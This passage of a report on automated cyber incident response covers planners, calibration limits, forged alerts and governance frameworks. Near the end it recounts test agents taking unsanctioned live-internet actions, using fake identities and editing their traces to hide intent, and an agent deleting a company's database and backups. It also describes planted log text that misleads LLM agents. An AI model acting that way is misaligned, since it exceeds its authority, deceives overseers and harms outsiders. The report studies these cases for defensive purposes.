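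Steps 3 and 4 can therefore work against each other. Suppose the lookahead predicts that one action would leave five more actions to take and each of the other two would leave ten. It has found a clearly better action, but the score is below 0.01, so the planner abstains. The planner acts only when the three predictions are so close that choosing the shortest hardly matters. Feedback can resolve this if it leads the model to propose the good action three times.

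Agreement does not prove accuracy either. If the model misclassifies a backup job as data theft, it may predict that each of three needless shutdowns leaves five more actions to take, which would give a perfect score of 1.

Hammar and colleagues also prove that, as the planner learns from feedback over K rounds, its total shortfall against always choosing the best action is at most a constant times √(number of possible actions × K × ln K). The proof assumes that the language model draws actions with exactly the right probabilities given the feedback so far, and that the feedback is right on average. The limit grows with the number of possible actions, so the guarantee is weaker when the language model can propose almost anything, which is its main attraction. Their illustration uses ten actions, and with 10,000 the limit would be about 32 times as large.

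### What the 5% limit covers

The 0.9 threshold comes from a calibration procedure. The researchers collected 100 sets of candidate actions in which the planner would have picked a bad action, meaning one that didn't bring recovery any closer. They then set the threshold high enough that at most four of the 100 scored above it. If a new bad proposal comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance that the proposal exceeds it is 5/101, or just under 5%.

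The result is a limit on the chance that the planner acts, given that its proposal is bad. It is easy to misread as a limit on the share of executed actions that are bad, which is

(bad proposals that pass) / (bad proposals that pass + good proposals that pass).

Suppose 20% of the model's proposals are bad, and 5% of the bad ones and 60% of the good ones pass. Out of 1,000 proposals, the planner executes 10 bad actions and 480 good ones, so about 2% of executed actions are bad. Now suppose the model faces a situation it handles poorly, so that 80% of its proposals are bad and only 20% of the good ones pass. The planner then executes 40 bad actions and 40 good ones, so half of executed actions are bad even though the 5% limit still holds.

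In the experiments, abstention cut the measured rate of bad actions from 6% to 2%. If errors were independent, a plan with 12 actions would still contain at least one bad action about 22% of the time at the lower rate.

Abstaining also leads to more proposals, any of which could be bad and still pass. If the model produced ten bad proposals in a row and each had a 5% chance of passing, there would be about a 40% chance that the planner acted on one of them. Good feedback should prevent such a run, but it also changes the prompt, so later proposals may no longer resemble those in the calibration set.

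### When the attacker writes part of the evidence

The calibration result assumes that every set of proposals, including the new one, is an independent draw from the same distribution. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary accidents but doubtful for attacks, because the attacker influences the logs that the language model takes as input.

An intruder could imitate a familiar ransomware infection on a healthy server while copying data from another. The model might then propose three slightly different ways of wiping the healthy server and predict the same recovery time for each. The intruder would be looking for bad proposals that earn high scores, and an ordinary calibration set may contain few of them. If he raised the pass rate of bad proposals from 5% to 50% in the first example, the share of executed actions that are bad would rise from 2% to about 17%.

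Incidents also stop being independent if the attacker can reuse a trick. Once he has found a log pattern that misleads the planner, he can use it at every company that runs the same model.

Hammar and colleagues don't discuss an attacker who adapts to the threshold. Engineers could calibrate on attacks designed to fool the planner, much as double-oracle methods train new attackers against a frozen defender. That would protect against the attacks they had found, but a new one could still push the pass rate above 5%. The planner needs no list of attacks, unlike an equilibrium computation, but its guarantee holds only while future incidents resemble past ones.

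### Comparing three incident-response agents

The 2026 planner is based on one that Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu described in 2025, which has no abstention step. The 2025 version tracks recovery with six yes-or-no questions: whether the team has contained the attack, understood its scope, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, hardened the system and restored services. For each of three candidate actions, the language model simulates three recoveries, each continuing until all six answers are yes. The software then picks the action whose simulated recoveries are shortest on average.

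The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) also guesses the attacker's tactics and predicts which alerts should come next. When the real alerts differ, it revises its guess and plans again. This addresses a weakness of the earlier stopping game, whose alert distributions stay fixed. However, the agent must choose its new guess from a supplied list of tactics. If the right one is missing, it can settle on a wrong one, as the defender in conjectural online learning could.

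| | 2025 planner | 2026 planner with abstention | Gao and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 14 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters, plus GPT-5.2 to revise the guess about tactics |
| Training examples | 68,000 | Same approach as the 2025 planner | 50,000 |
| How it limits errors | Picks the shortest simulated recovery | Also abstains and asks for feedback | Also replans when alerts contradict its predictions |
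| Test data | Logs of 25 incidents and 5 false alarms | Logs of 25 incidents | Incident logs from earlier research |
| Result | 13.46 actions on average | 12.02 actions on average | Recovery up to 23% faster than with frontier models |

The best general-purpose model in the first two tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, needed 16.21 actions. The planners used 17% and 26% fewer with a model small enough to run on an organisation's own hardware, which is useful for a company that doesn't want to send its logs to an outside provider. The comparison models date from 2025, so these results don't show how newer ones would do.

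In the 2025 study, specialised training and lookahead planning both contributed a lot. Without the training, the average number of actions rose from 13.46 to 25.68, and without the lookahead it rose to 20.87. Retrieving current threat information made a smaller difference. On two simulated incidents, the planner did about as well as a standard reinforcement-learning method that needed 10 to 20 minutes of training for each incident.

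Hammar and colleagues had frontier models generate nearly all the training examples and made the other 500 from attacks on their own test network.

The 2025 theory is also demanding. It guarantees that the planner picks a useful action, if the candidates include one, provided the model predicts the effects of actions accurately enough. For example, if recovery takes at most ten more steps, both in reality and in the model's prediction, and the least helpful useful action saves one step, the errors in the predicted probabilities must add up to less than 0.005. Hammar and colleagues found that hallucinations fell more slowly than the theory predicts as they added candidates, and concluded that the theory's conditions didn't fully hold.

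The first two tests measure "recovery time" in actions, not minutes. In one published example, unplugging an infected server and upgrading every server from Windows XP each count as one action, so a plan with fewer actions might take longer. Gao and colleagues define recovery time in minutes, so their 23% isn't directly comparable with the other figures.

When the 2026 planner abstained in its test, it also received a written explanation of why its preferred action would or wouldn't work. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu describe no such feedback for the frontier models, so some of the planner's advantage may come from the feedback.

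The agents worked from logs of past attacks, and the researchers themselves wrote the correct responses for the two planners. A recorded attacker can't switch to another server when the defender isolates the first. Gao and colleagues' instructions to their model restrict the attacker further. They allow each of the six answers to change only from no to yes, so in the model's simulations an attacker who has lost access can never get back in.

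These studies also say little about false alarms. The 2025 test included five, and its published averages don't report them separately.

### Which human tasks each system removes

IBM has launched a commercial incident-response service based on language models. But Hammar and colleagues leave a trial of their own planner with working security staff to future work, and recommend that in most cases people check its actions before they are executed.

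| System | Human work it takes over | Human work it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Cut-the-Rope | Drawing the attack graph and working out where to inspect | Checking the graph's links and carrying out tests that produce the logs |
| 2025 planner | Interpreting logs and drafting a response plan | Checking the plan before anyone carries it out |
| 2026 planner | The same, and rejecting some bad proposals | Giving feedback and labelling bad proposals for calibration |
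| Gao and colleagues' agent | Interpreting logs, revising the theory of the attack and turning the plan into commands | Supplying the list of possible tactics |

Calibration can take a lot of work. If 6% of proposals are bad, as in the test without abstention, someone has to check about 1,700 to find 100 bad ones, and may have to do so again when the network, the model or the attacks change.

Abstention also produces requests for feedback. The 2026 planner made 2.24 requests on average, about half of them (1.13) unnecessary. An up-to-date digital twin could handle some requests without a person, but each one that needs an expert involves the delay discussed earlier.

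None of the three response agents takes over setting the costs of actions. The two planners minimise the number of actions, so they count isolating a hospital's medication server the same as isolating a spare laptop. Their instructions include avoiding unnecessary disruption but don't define how much is too much. Gao and colleagues count the minutes an action takes, so isolating a machine counts for little because it takes only seconds. A ward manager could have debated a stated cost of 90 or 10, but without one she would have to find the problem by reading the plan.

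## How automated responses can cause harm

Automated software that mistakes a backup job for an attack can take every machine it controls offline before anyone notices, whereas an analyst who makes the same mistake usually takes one server offline, and a colleague can tell her to restore it. An attacker who wants a server offline may also provoke this mistake.

### One mistake on many machines

Software that acts on every alert will often respond needlessly, even if false alerts are much rarer than in the triage example. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) cites surveys that put the share of false alerts at 20% to 32%.

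A response can also disrupt users without hindering the attacker. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that certain important actions by two defenders from the CAGE-2 contest were ineffective 40% to 99% of the time. If restoring a server failed that often, its users would still lose the service at each attempt.

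Mistaken automated responses do much more harm when they happen together. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and its software needlessly isolates one a day on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of isolating more than ten machines on the same day is about one in 100 million. Now suppose all the machines follow the same strategy, and on one day in 1,000 a harmless event triggers it to isolate them all. The average is still one machine a day, but about once every three years the company loses all of them at once.

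A payoff that subtracts a fixed amount for each needless isolation treats isolating 1,000 machines one at a time as equal to isolating all 1,000 at once. But the other machines can often take over the work of a single offline machine, which is impossible when all 1,000 are offline together.

In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty content update for its Falcon security software, which disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world, as Dark Reading's *When Cybersecurity Tools Backfire* recounts. The outage came from the update, which belonged to a category of threat information called "Rapid Response Content", and not from an automated decision to shut down machines that seemed compromised. It shows what could happen if a vendor distributed a flawed response strategy to all its customers in the same way, but it is not evidence of how often automated defenders misjudge attacks.

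The best precaution is to try a new strategy on a few machines first. This catches faults that appear immediately, but not one that appears only during the year-end backup. The organisation therefore also needs to limit how many machines the software can isolate at once. Running different strategies on different machines helps only if they make different mistakes, and two defenders trained on the same alerts would probably both mistake the backup for an attack.

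### Responses that the attacker wants

If a playbook revokes an account after ten wrong passwords, anyone who knows an accounts clerk's username can lock her out. The attacker doesn't need to break in, because the automated response causes the outage.

Hammar and Stadler's stopping game seems well suited to this kind of attacker. It is zero-sum, so he gains whatever the defender loses, including the penalty of 2/l for a needless action with l actions left. If the defender wasted all seven actions before an intrusion, he would gain

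2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7) ≈ 5.2,

leaving out discounting. That is about what he gets from two and a half minutes of undisturbed intrusion.

But the attacker in this game can't forge alerts to provoke those responses. In Hammar and Stadler's model, alerts depend only on whether an intrusion is under way, so nothing the attacker does before breaking in changes them. He can make the defender more suspicious only through his strategy, because a defender that expects him to break in soon starts with a stronger belief that an intrusion is under way.

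The attacker doesn't benefit from breaking in just to set off alerts either. Once an intrusion is under way, the game rewards the defender for responding, so a gateway block lowers the attacker's payoff by 20 instead of raising it by 2, as it would without an intrusion. Clients lose service in both cases, so an attacker who wanted the outage would be satisfied either way. He also can't set off alerts, withdraw and let the defender cut off its own clients, because the game ends when he withdraws.

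The model therefore covers an attacker who benefits from the defender's mistakes but not one who causes them by forging alerts, so the equilibrium's limit on average losses does not apply to an attacker who forges alerts.

In the earlier calculation, a high alert count had a probability of 0.6 during an intrusion and 0.1 otherwise, so two in a row raised the belief that an intrusion was under way from 0.10 to 0.80. If an outsider forges alerts to force a high count in half of the steps without an intrusion, high counts occur in 55% of those steps, and the correct belief after two in a row is only 0.12. A defender that doesn't account for the forgery still calculates 0.80 and may shut down a service.

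Engineers could add forged alerts to the model, but the defender would then learn almost nothing from high alert counts, and a real intruder could hide among the forgeries. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* describes a "nuisance" adversary who keeps raising alarms, perhaps so that administrators will disable or ignore them before another attack. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) reports that in March 2001 the FBI warned about Stick, a program that automated floods of false alerts. A flood wastes the attention of people who read the alerts, and it can trigger the response directly if software acts on them.

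Forgery is also likely to be cheap. Huang and Zhu assume in their model that feints take fewer resources than real attacks.

It is best to base disruptive responses on evidence that an outsider can't easily create. Suppose the server has a sensor that outsiders can't influence and that is as informative as an unforged alert count. After the two suspicious counts, a positive reading raises the correct belief from 0.12 to 0.44, and a negative one lowers it to 0.06. The decision then depends mostly on the sensor. An intruder who has taken over the server may also control the sensor, but by then there is a real intrusion to respond to.

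In experiments reported in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) manipulated language-model agents that read an IT system's operating records and correct faults. Specially written requests left misleading entries in the records, and the agents then compromised the machines they were maintaining. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a filter that took account of the records' structure blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) treats self-inflicted outages as one of the most serious failures of such agents and restricts the model to a closed list of actions.

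### Tampering with what the defender sees and learns

An attacker who wants to stay hidden tries instead to stop the automated defender from responding. The attacker can try to falsify the data the defender observes during an attack or, if the defender keeps learning after deployment, the data it learns from.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) tested tampering during training on an emulated network of 32 nodes. They trained two defenders with different learning algorithms. Each could isolate and patch a node, reconnect it, or move a critical server. Without tampering, one saved 21 nodes and the other 20.

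The attacker then falsified two readings at each step, so that one healthy node looked compromised and one compromised node looked healthy. The average number of nodes saved fell to 3.3 and 4.9. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this attacker was unrealistic, because it could inspect the defender's model and choose any two nodes. When they restricted the attacker to a few fixed nodes, the defenders still saved less than half as many nodes as they did without tampering.

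An attacker who couldn't see the model practised on a substitute he had trained, and did almost as well as one who could see it, even when the substitute used a different learning algorithm. If a company runs two learning algorithms, one attack may therefore work against both.

Other forms of tampering had less effect. Reversing the sign of 5% of the rewards delayed training but didn't change what the defender eventually learned. Han and colleagues also found that preventing a particular response was more effective than inducing a particular wrong one. In this experiment, at least, tampering was better suited to protecting an intrusion from the defender than to making the defender cause a chosen outage.

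One countermeasure slightly increased the reward when the defender deliberately chose an action that turned out well. This made training much less vulnerable, but it was tested with only one of the algorithms and against an attacker who didn't know about it. An organisation could avoid the problem by freezing the strategy and retraining only on data that people have checked, but the defender would then adapt more slowly when the network changed.

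In *Network Defense is Not a Game*, Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021) consider direct falsification less realistic because the attacker would have to alter traffic and logs, which encryption can prevent. Encryption protects a log on its way to the defender, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls the machine that writes the log.

A greater concern is an attacker who changes what the defender observes by behaving like an ordinary user. In one study, an automated defender watched counts of file transfers, logins and other events on a network of ten nodes, and could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network. With the best settings, it learned to let the attacker steal fake data from the decoy. When the attacker added only actions typical of ordinary users, the defender didn't learn a suitable strategy, and the attacker usually stole the real data.

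Every log entry in this attack is genuine, so checking the logs for tampering would find nothing. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021), the team's earlier paper, describes how an attacker could first work out which observations would mislead the defender most and then find actions likely to produce them. Molina-Markham and colleagues recommend training and testing on a wide range of networks and attackers instead of one fixed game. This is sensible but, like double-oracle training, it covers only situations that the engineers' simulator allows.

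Language models have a similar weakness, because attackers write some of the text in security logs. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found that planted text misled a small model in 26.6% of attempts on average and in 11.8% with their strongest defence. However, the logs were synthetic and the model couldn't carry out any response.

### Automated systems that react to one another

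A response changes the network, and another automated system may classify the change as an attack. Suppose ten servers share 10,000 requests a second equally, and each has a defender that isolates the server if its load exceeds 1,300. After two servers are isolated, the remaining eight handle 1,250 requests each. Isolating a third raises the load to about 1,430, so the other seven defenders isolate their servers too. The first three responses may all have been correct, and an engineer who tested each defender separately would have found nothing wrong.

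How far such a chain spreads depends on r, the average number of further responses that each response sets off. If r is below 1, one initial response leads on average to

1 / (1 − r)

responses in total. That is 2 responses if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, only the size of the network limits the average.

Defenders that share their conclusions can also count the same evidence twice. In the belief example, one high alert count raises the belief from 0.10 to 0.40. If a second defender sees the same count and reports it as its own finding, the first may update again to 0.80, and both systems would then be confident of an intrusion based on one alert count.

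Lohn and colleagues expected that building and training a single defender for everything would be infeasible, so they suggested several interacting agents, according to a summary of their report by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. One agent might examine the processes on a computer and tell a second agent whether the computer is infected. The second agent, which isolates computers, would treat each one as either infected or clean. If the first agent is only 60% sure and reports "infected", the second cannot take that doubt into account.

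The agents should therefore tell each other their probabilities, what evidence they rest on, and what actions they have taken. If a surge in traffic is just as likely after another agent isolates a system as it is during an attack, the surge has no weight as evidence under Bayes' rule. Within one company, engineers can build in this communication and test the agents together. This is much harder between companies, which may not know what software the others run.

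The published tests described earlier used one defender or a team on the same network, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if defenders from separate organisations reacted to each other.

### Damage to other people's networks

The address an attack seems to come from may belong to someone other than the attacker. The attacker may have faked it, as in one of Hammar's experiments, or may be working through a hospital's hacked server. A medical supplier that blocks the address could cut off the hospital's orders. The supplier's monitoring might show only that the attack had stopped.

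A defender that ignores outside harm acts too readily. In the earlier one-step rule, a needless response cost the organisation C and a needed one brought a benefit of B, so the defender should act when its belief exceeded C/(C + B). Suppose the response also does harm E to outsiders, whether or not there is an intrusion. The cost of a needless response rises to C + E and the benefit of a needed one falls to B − E, which gives a threshold of

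(C + E) / (C + B).

If C is 10 and B is 90, a defender that ignores outsiders' losses (E) will find the response worthwhile once the probability of an intrusion exceeds 0.10. Counting an E of 40 raises that threshold to 0.50. If E is 90 or more, the response isn't worthwhile even when the defender is certain of an intrusion. The organisation may have no idea how large E is, because it can't see what depends on the traffic it blocks.

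*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes a hypothetical case involving an electricity grid. An automated defender detects what look like malicious commands in a substation. Within milliseconds it isolates part of the network, reroutes control traffic and blocks outside sources. These actions might prevent a wider failure, but they might also disrupt connected systems in another country before any operator knows about them. If they do, no individual will have approved them, and responsibility will be spread among the designers, vendors, operators and owners.

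Yazdinejad and colleagues designed the scenario to expose gaps in governance, so it isn't evidence that such disruption has occurred. They emphasise that most real systems in critical infrastructure remain tightly constrained. Under current practice, an automated defender would typically need human authorisation to change the settings of the relays that protect the grid.

The simplest safeguard is to restrict automated actions to the organisation's own machines and accounts. This prevents the software from tampering with a suspected attacker's computer, which may belong to an innocent company. The software can still affect outsiders, for example by isolating the organisation's payment server and so stopping other people's payments. Connected organisations therefore need to agree in advance which services the software must leave running and whom to call. Gilbert + Tobin note that contracts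 can allocate some of the risk but don't adequately cover regulatory penalties, customers' claims or damage to reputation.

### Agents that exceed their authority

A language-model agent with a command line and an internet connection isn't confined to a list of approved actions, so it can also do harm that nobody foresaw.

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed a serious example. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber-attack exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

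In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm.

These were attack tests, not defensive deployments. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not specifically told them to keep away from real people. Some instructions contained errors that led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

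The figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the unsanctioned actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and files that later agents found and used. The runs therefore weren't independent, so the 21% isn't a general rate of misbehaviour.

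The incident is still relevant to defence because the agents exceeded their authority in order to complete the task. A defensive agent told to remove an intruder might likewise use a password it had found, or follow the intruder into a supplier's network. AISI's security team noticed the behaviour only on 28 July, three days after it began, when unusual traffic left a test system. The team then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI now plans to restrict internet access and monitor tests as they run.

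In a case closer to incident response, Vallas reports in *Containing AI agents of chaos* that an AI agent trying to fix what looked like a configuration or credential fault deleted the customer database and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. The agent had found a credential with excessive permissions in an unrelated file. Vallas works for a security company that has an interest in physical barriers against such agents, and the agent was repairing a fault, not responding to an attack. But no reviewer could have intervened in nine seconds, and deleting the backups removed the usual means of recovery. An agent that may repair systems should therefore have no access that would let it delete the backups.

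### Outages and delays caused by people

People also cause outages when they respond to threats. In October 2026, organisations rushed to fix serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency urged them to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*. The emergency affected banks, airlines, government services, Wikipedia and parts of the BBC. Some of these shutdowns may have prevented much worse damage, but nobody can tell from the outage alone which sites attackers would have reached.

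Another series of outages followed in November. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes some to a rapid succession of security patches and others to routine faults. IBTimes UK reports that Microsoft's outage began when a network change exposed a defect in an earlier fix. Not all of these outages can therefore be counted as harm from security responses.

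The harm from a slow response is harder to see, because the attacker causes the damage. The Dutch institute needed more than a day to contain the attackers who entered its ticketing system in September, and most of that delay would not appear in a list of outages. A record of only interrupted services makes a hesitant team look safer than it is.

These cases don't show whether people or software do more harm overall. Finding out would require measuring needless responses, hours of lost service and damage during delays for both people and software on similar networks. The Swedish cyber-range test made a comparison of this kind on a very small scale, and the human operators did far better than the software against the exploring attacker. No team in that test had to protect hundreds of networks at once, where software's speed might matter more.

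Even a large trial could miss the worst automated failures. In the example with 1,000 machines, the shared strategy isolates all of them on one day in 1,000. A year-long trial would have a 69% chance of including no such day, and the software would then appear to make no needless isolations.

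## Limiting what an automated defender may do alone

A year without a needless shutdown may just be luck, so an organisation can't rely on trials alone to find out what its software might do. It can limit the harm in advance by deciding which responses the software may carry out without human approval. Engineers can then enforce those limits through the software's permissions, so that a forbidden action fails even if the strategy selects it.

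### Permission for each action

Researchers often assign one level of autonomy to a whole system. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses four levels for security agents built on language models. At level 0 the agent only makes recommendations, and at level 1 it assists a human operator. At level 2 it carries out parts of a job but needs approval at critical points, and at level 3 it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

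A single level of authority is poorly suited to software that can both copy a log file and shut down a factory. An organisation can instead set authority for each action, based on how easily staff can undo it, how many machines and people it affects, how critical they are, and how confident the software is that an intrusion is under way. The table shows an example for an imaginary manufacturer. Its belief thresholds are invented, but a real organisation could calculate its own from the earlier rule b > C/(C + B), where C is the cost of a needless response and B the benefit of a needed one.

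| Action | Can staff undo it? | What it affects | Belief required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy logs and memory from a workstation | Nothing to undo | One machine, slightly slower for a few minutes | 0.01 | Software |
| Block an outside address for an hour | Yes, the block expires by itself | Anyone who uses that address | 0.10 | Software, and an analyst reviews the block next morning |
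| Isolate a clerk's workstation | Yes, within minutes | One machine and one person's work | 0.30 | Software, for up to five machines an hour, and it notifies an analyst at once |
| Revoke the payroll administrator's account | Partly, but late wages stay late | Everyone on the payroll | 0.80 | Analyst on duty, after a proposal from the software |
| Shut down the plant's control network | Only slowly, and physical damage may be permanent | The whole plant and the people in it | No figure is enough | Plant manager, advised by the head of security |

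The plant manager makes the last decision because a security analyst may not know what happens to a furnace when its operators can no longer see the temperature. Speed can still be an argument for automation, as in Yazdinejad and colleagues' grid scenario, where the defender acts within milliseconds. A narrower action can sometimes allow a fast response without bypassing the manager. If the plant can run without its office network, the software could cut the link between the two, blocking an intruder's route while the manager decides about the shutdown.

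Confidence deserves less weight than the other three considerations. People can work out in advance how many machines an action affects and whether they can reverse it, but the software calculates its belief during the attack, from evidence that the attacker may have forged. In the earlier forgery example, the defender calculated a belief of 0.80 when the correct figure was 0.12. A limit of five workstations an hour applies whatever belief the software calculates.

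A limit on what an automated defender may do alone has to apply to all its actions together. Otherwise, a defender that may isolate one workstation can isolate 1,000 of them one by one, causing a company-wide shutdown that nobody approved. The limit can also give an attack time to spread. If the limit is five machines, for example, fast malware may infect forty while the defender waits for permission to isolate the sixth.

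Engineers also need to include the limits in the game when they compute the strategy. Suppose a company using the earlier stopping game requires a person to approve blocking the gateway. A strategy computed without that rule may delay a milder action because the game lets the software block the gateway later. If nobody answers the approval request at night, the defender will have passed up the milder action and be unable to block the gateway.

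### From the 2023 roadmap to the NCSC's five criteria

In their 2023 roadmap, Lohn and colleagues called for policy guidance on how capable and trustworthy a defender must be before it may make decisions of a given risk. They suggested the guidance could resemble the levels of autonomy for vehicles and might vary with the threat. They didn't set the thresholds, and they found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use at the time. They also argued that some situations don't need autonomy, such as those where speed isn't the limiting factor.

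Besides requiring that people can direct and observe the software, Lohn and colleagues wanted it to record its decisions and reasons, even when it acts too fast for anyone to follow. They also wanted it to resist theft and tampering, adapt to new threats, and work on networks that differ from the one it trained on. The defenders described earlier often fail this last requirement, as Cardiff did on the rearranged CAGE-2 network.

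Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is planning a national system called Cyber Shield, in which "red" agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents defend against threats in real time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. But in September 2026 Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. His argument starts from the observation that an attacker's problems are largely technical.

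*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises the argument that an attacker's software gets a clear signal when an exploit works. A defender often has no such signal, and its mistakes affect the systems it is supposed to protect. Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that causes the same outage, except that they could complain to the people responsible for the defence.

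The NCSC's method rates the risk of automating a defensive action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Most of these correspond closely to the considerations in the table. Predictability is a useful addition if it means how well people can foresee the effects of a response, as distinct from how confident the software is about the attack. An automated defender may assign a 99% probability to a server being compromised but be unable to predict which other services will fail if that server is taken offline.

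The lowest-risk actions are often those that advise a person, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Chismon says researchers still need to find ways to prove that supposedly low-risk changes to a system really are low risk. One of his examples is proving that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect.

Suppose software proposes to close a remote-access route because a 30-day log shows that nobody has used it. A supplier that connects once every 91 days has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing in that log, so the route might look unused when it isn't. A longer log would include this supplier but might miss one that connects only for the annual audit.

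The five criteria help an organisation rank its options, but they don't show that the option ranked least risky is safe to automate. Martin reports that Chismon himself sees making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy as an unsolved problem. Neither Martin nor ITPro reports a trial of the method.

A simpler proposal is to write down what the AI may do alone. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* is a template with a row for each security workflow. It records how independently the AI may take each kind of action in that workflow, who is accountable for the result, when someone can approve or reverse an action, what risk remains, and which events or date will trigger a review of the decision. Its example is an agent that removes phishing emails. The agent can safely read every mailbox but might permanently delete a legitimate message. Many organisations apparently lack such a record.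 In a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, 39% said their use of generative AI for security was informal, with no policy.

### SecODD's boundary around the software

The most detailed proposal borrows from the regulation of self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, define the equivalent for a cyber defender as a set of permitted combinations:

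permitted domain ⊆ assets × times × data sensitivity × responses.

The software may act only if the full combination of action, target and operating conditions is in the permitted set. In one example, during normal supervised operation, it may isolate a machine that isn't part of the live service. During maintenance, or when information about planned changes is missing, it can only advise. It may never revoke credentials across a whole customer organisation.

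Kang and colleagues also define four control states. In the advisory state, a person ratifies each proposal. In the reversible state, the software can take actions that staff can undo within a set time. In the high-impact state, it carries out actions that people authorised in advance, and a review must follow. In the halted state, the software stops and keeps only minimal authority. Four engineering requirements apply to these states:

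| Requirement | What must be possible | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Reconstructing every decision from records the software cannot rewrite | At least 95% of the required records are available |
| Intervention | A qualified person can understand an action and override it in time | 95% of overrides arrive within the limit, and two people approve the highest-impact actions |
| Rollback | Staff can undo reversible actions and have a fallback for the others | Rehearsals succeed within the time allowed |
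| Safe state | An operator can halt the software by at least two independent routes | The halt works and reduces the software's authority |

The organisation can change the numerical thresholds and should look closely at both 95% figures. If an investigation needs 20 records, the logging check allows one to be missing, possibly the record of the command that caused the outage. If 4% of requests come in the middle of the night, all of them could receive late answers and the system would still pass the intervention check.

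Kang and colleagues tested the framework on two invented incidents. In the first, software misclassifies an approved bulk migration as ransomware because the migration renames many files at once. The software isolates a critical server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account that the service runs under, which disrupts customers. The action passes the logging, intervention and rollback checks but fails the boundary check because the permitted domain didn't include the migration period.

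This incident also exposes a problem in applying the framework. Kang and colleagues assign the software to the reversible state, although they list freezing such an account on a critical workload as a high-impact action. Their rules require two approvals for high-impact actions that affect identities or customer-facing systems. If three specialists can misclassify an action in their own example, a busy company could easily do the same.

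In the second incident, maintenance disturbs the clocks that one-time login codes depend on, so legitimate users can't log in. The software classifies the failures as an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the organisation. It escalates to a person only after the lockout. Kang and colleagues recommend removing organisation-wide revocation from the software's default authority and using narrower responses, such as limiting login attempts or asking users for more proof of identity.

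SecODD also lets the boundary expand in an emergency. A severe ransomware indicator, combined with a recent check that the system is genuine, may temporarily allow the software to isolate machines in the live service. That could protect the company from real ransomware, but the harmless migration in the first incident might trigger the same exception. Requiring two independent indicators, as Kang and colleagues propose, should help, provided one event, such as a mass renaming of files, can't trigger both.

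Kang and colleagues worked out the passes and failures on paper as illustrations, without measurements from a security operations centre. They say the thresholds still need calibration with real override drills, incident records and trials in which the software proposes actions without taking them. The framework is specific enough to test, but it has not yet been shown to reduce harm.

### What rollback can restore

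Rollback lets people give software more authority, because a mistake lasts only until somebody reverses it. But reversing the action doesn't always undo the harm. A clerk still loses the hour that a workstation was offline, and a hospital may miss a dose of medicine in that time. Someone also has to notice the mistake before reversing it, so the useful measure is the time from the action to full recovery.

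If the intrusion was real, rollback gives the attacker access to the machine again. Staff therefore need a way to restore the service without restoring the attacker's connection. For a file server, they might first allow access from two known workstations and keep every other connection closed.

Some actions can't be rolled back, as when the agent in the PocketOS case deleted the backups. The time limit for overriding an action has to be shorter than the time the action takes to do irreversible harm. If nobody can respond that quickly, the software shouldn't have permission to take the action.

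Each network also needs its own definition of a safe state. The NCSC's interim advice, reported in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, is that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. But an automated defender may already have isolated twenty machines when it is halted. Reconnecting them may release an intruder, while leaving them isolated prolongs the outage until staff have checked each one. A halt also leaves the network with less protection, so an attacker who can trigger one can disable the defence. Kang and colleagues therefore require that stopping the software doesn't open new routes for attack.

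### How much autonomy is in use

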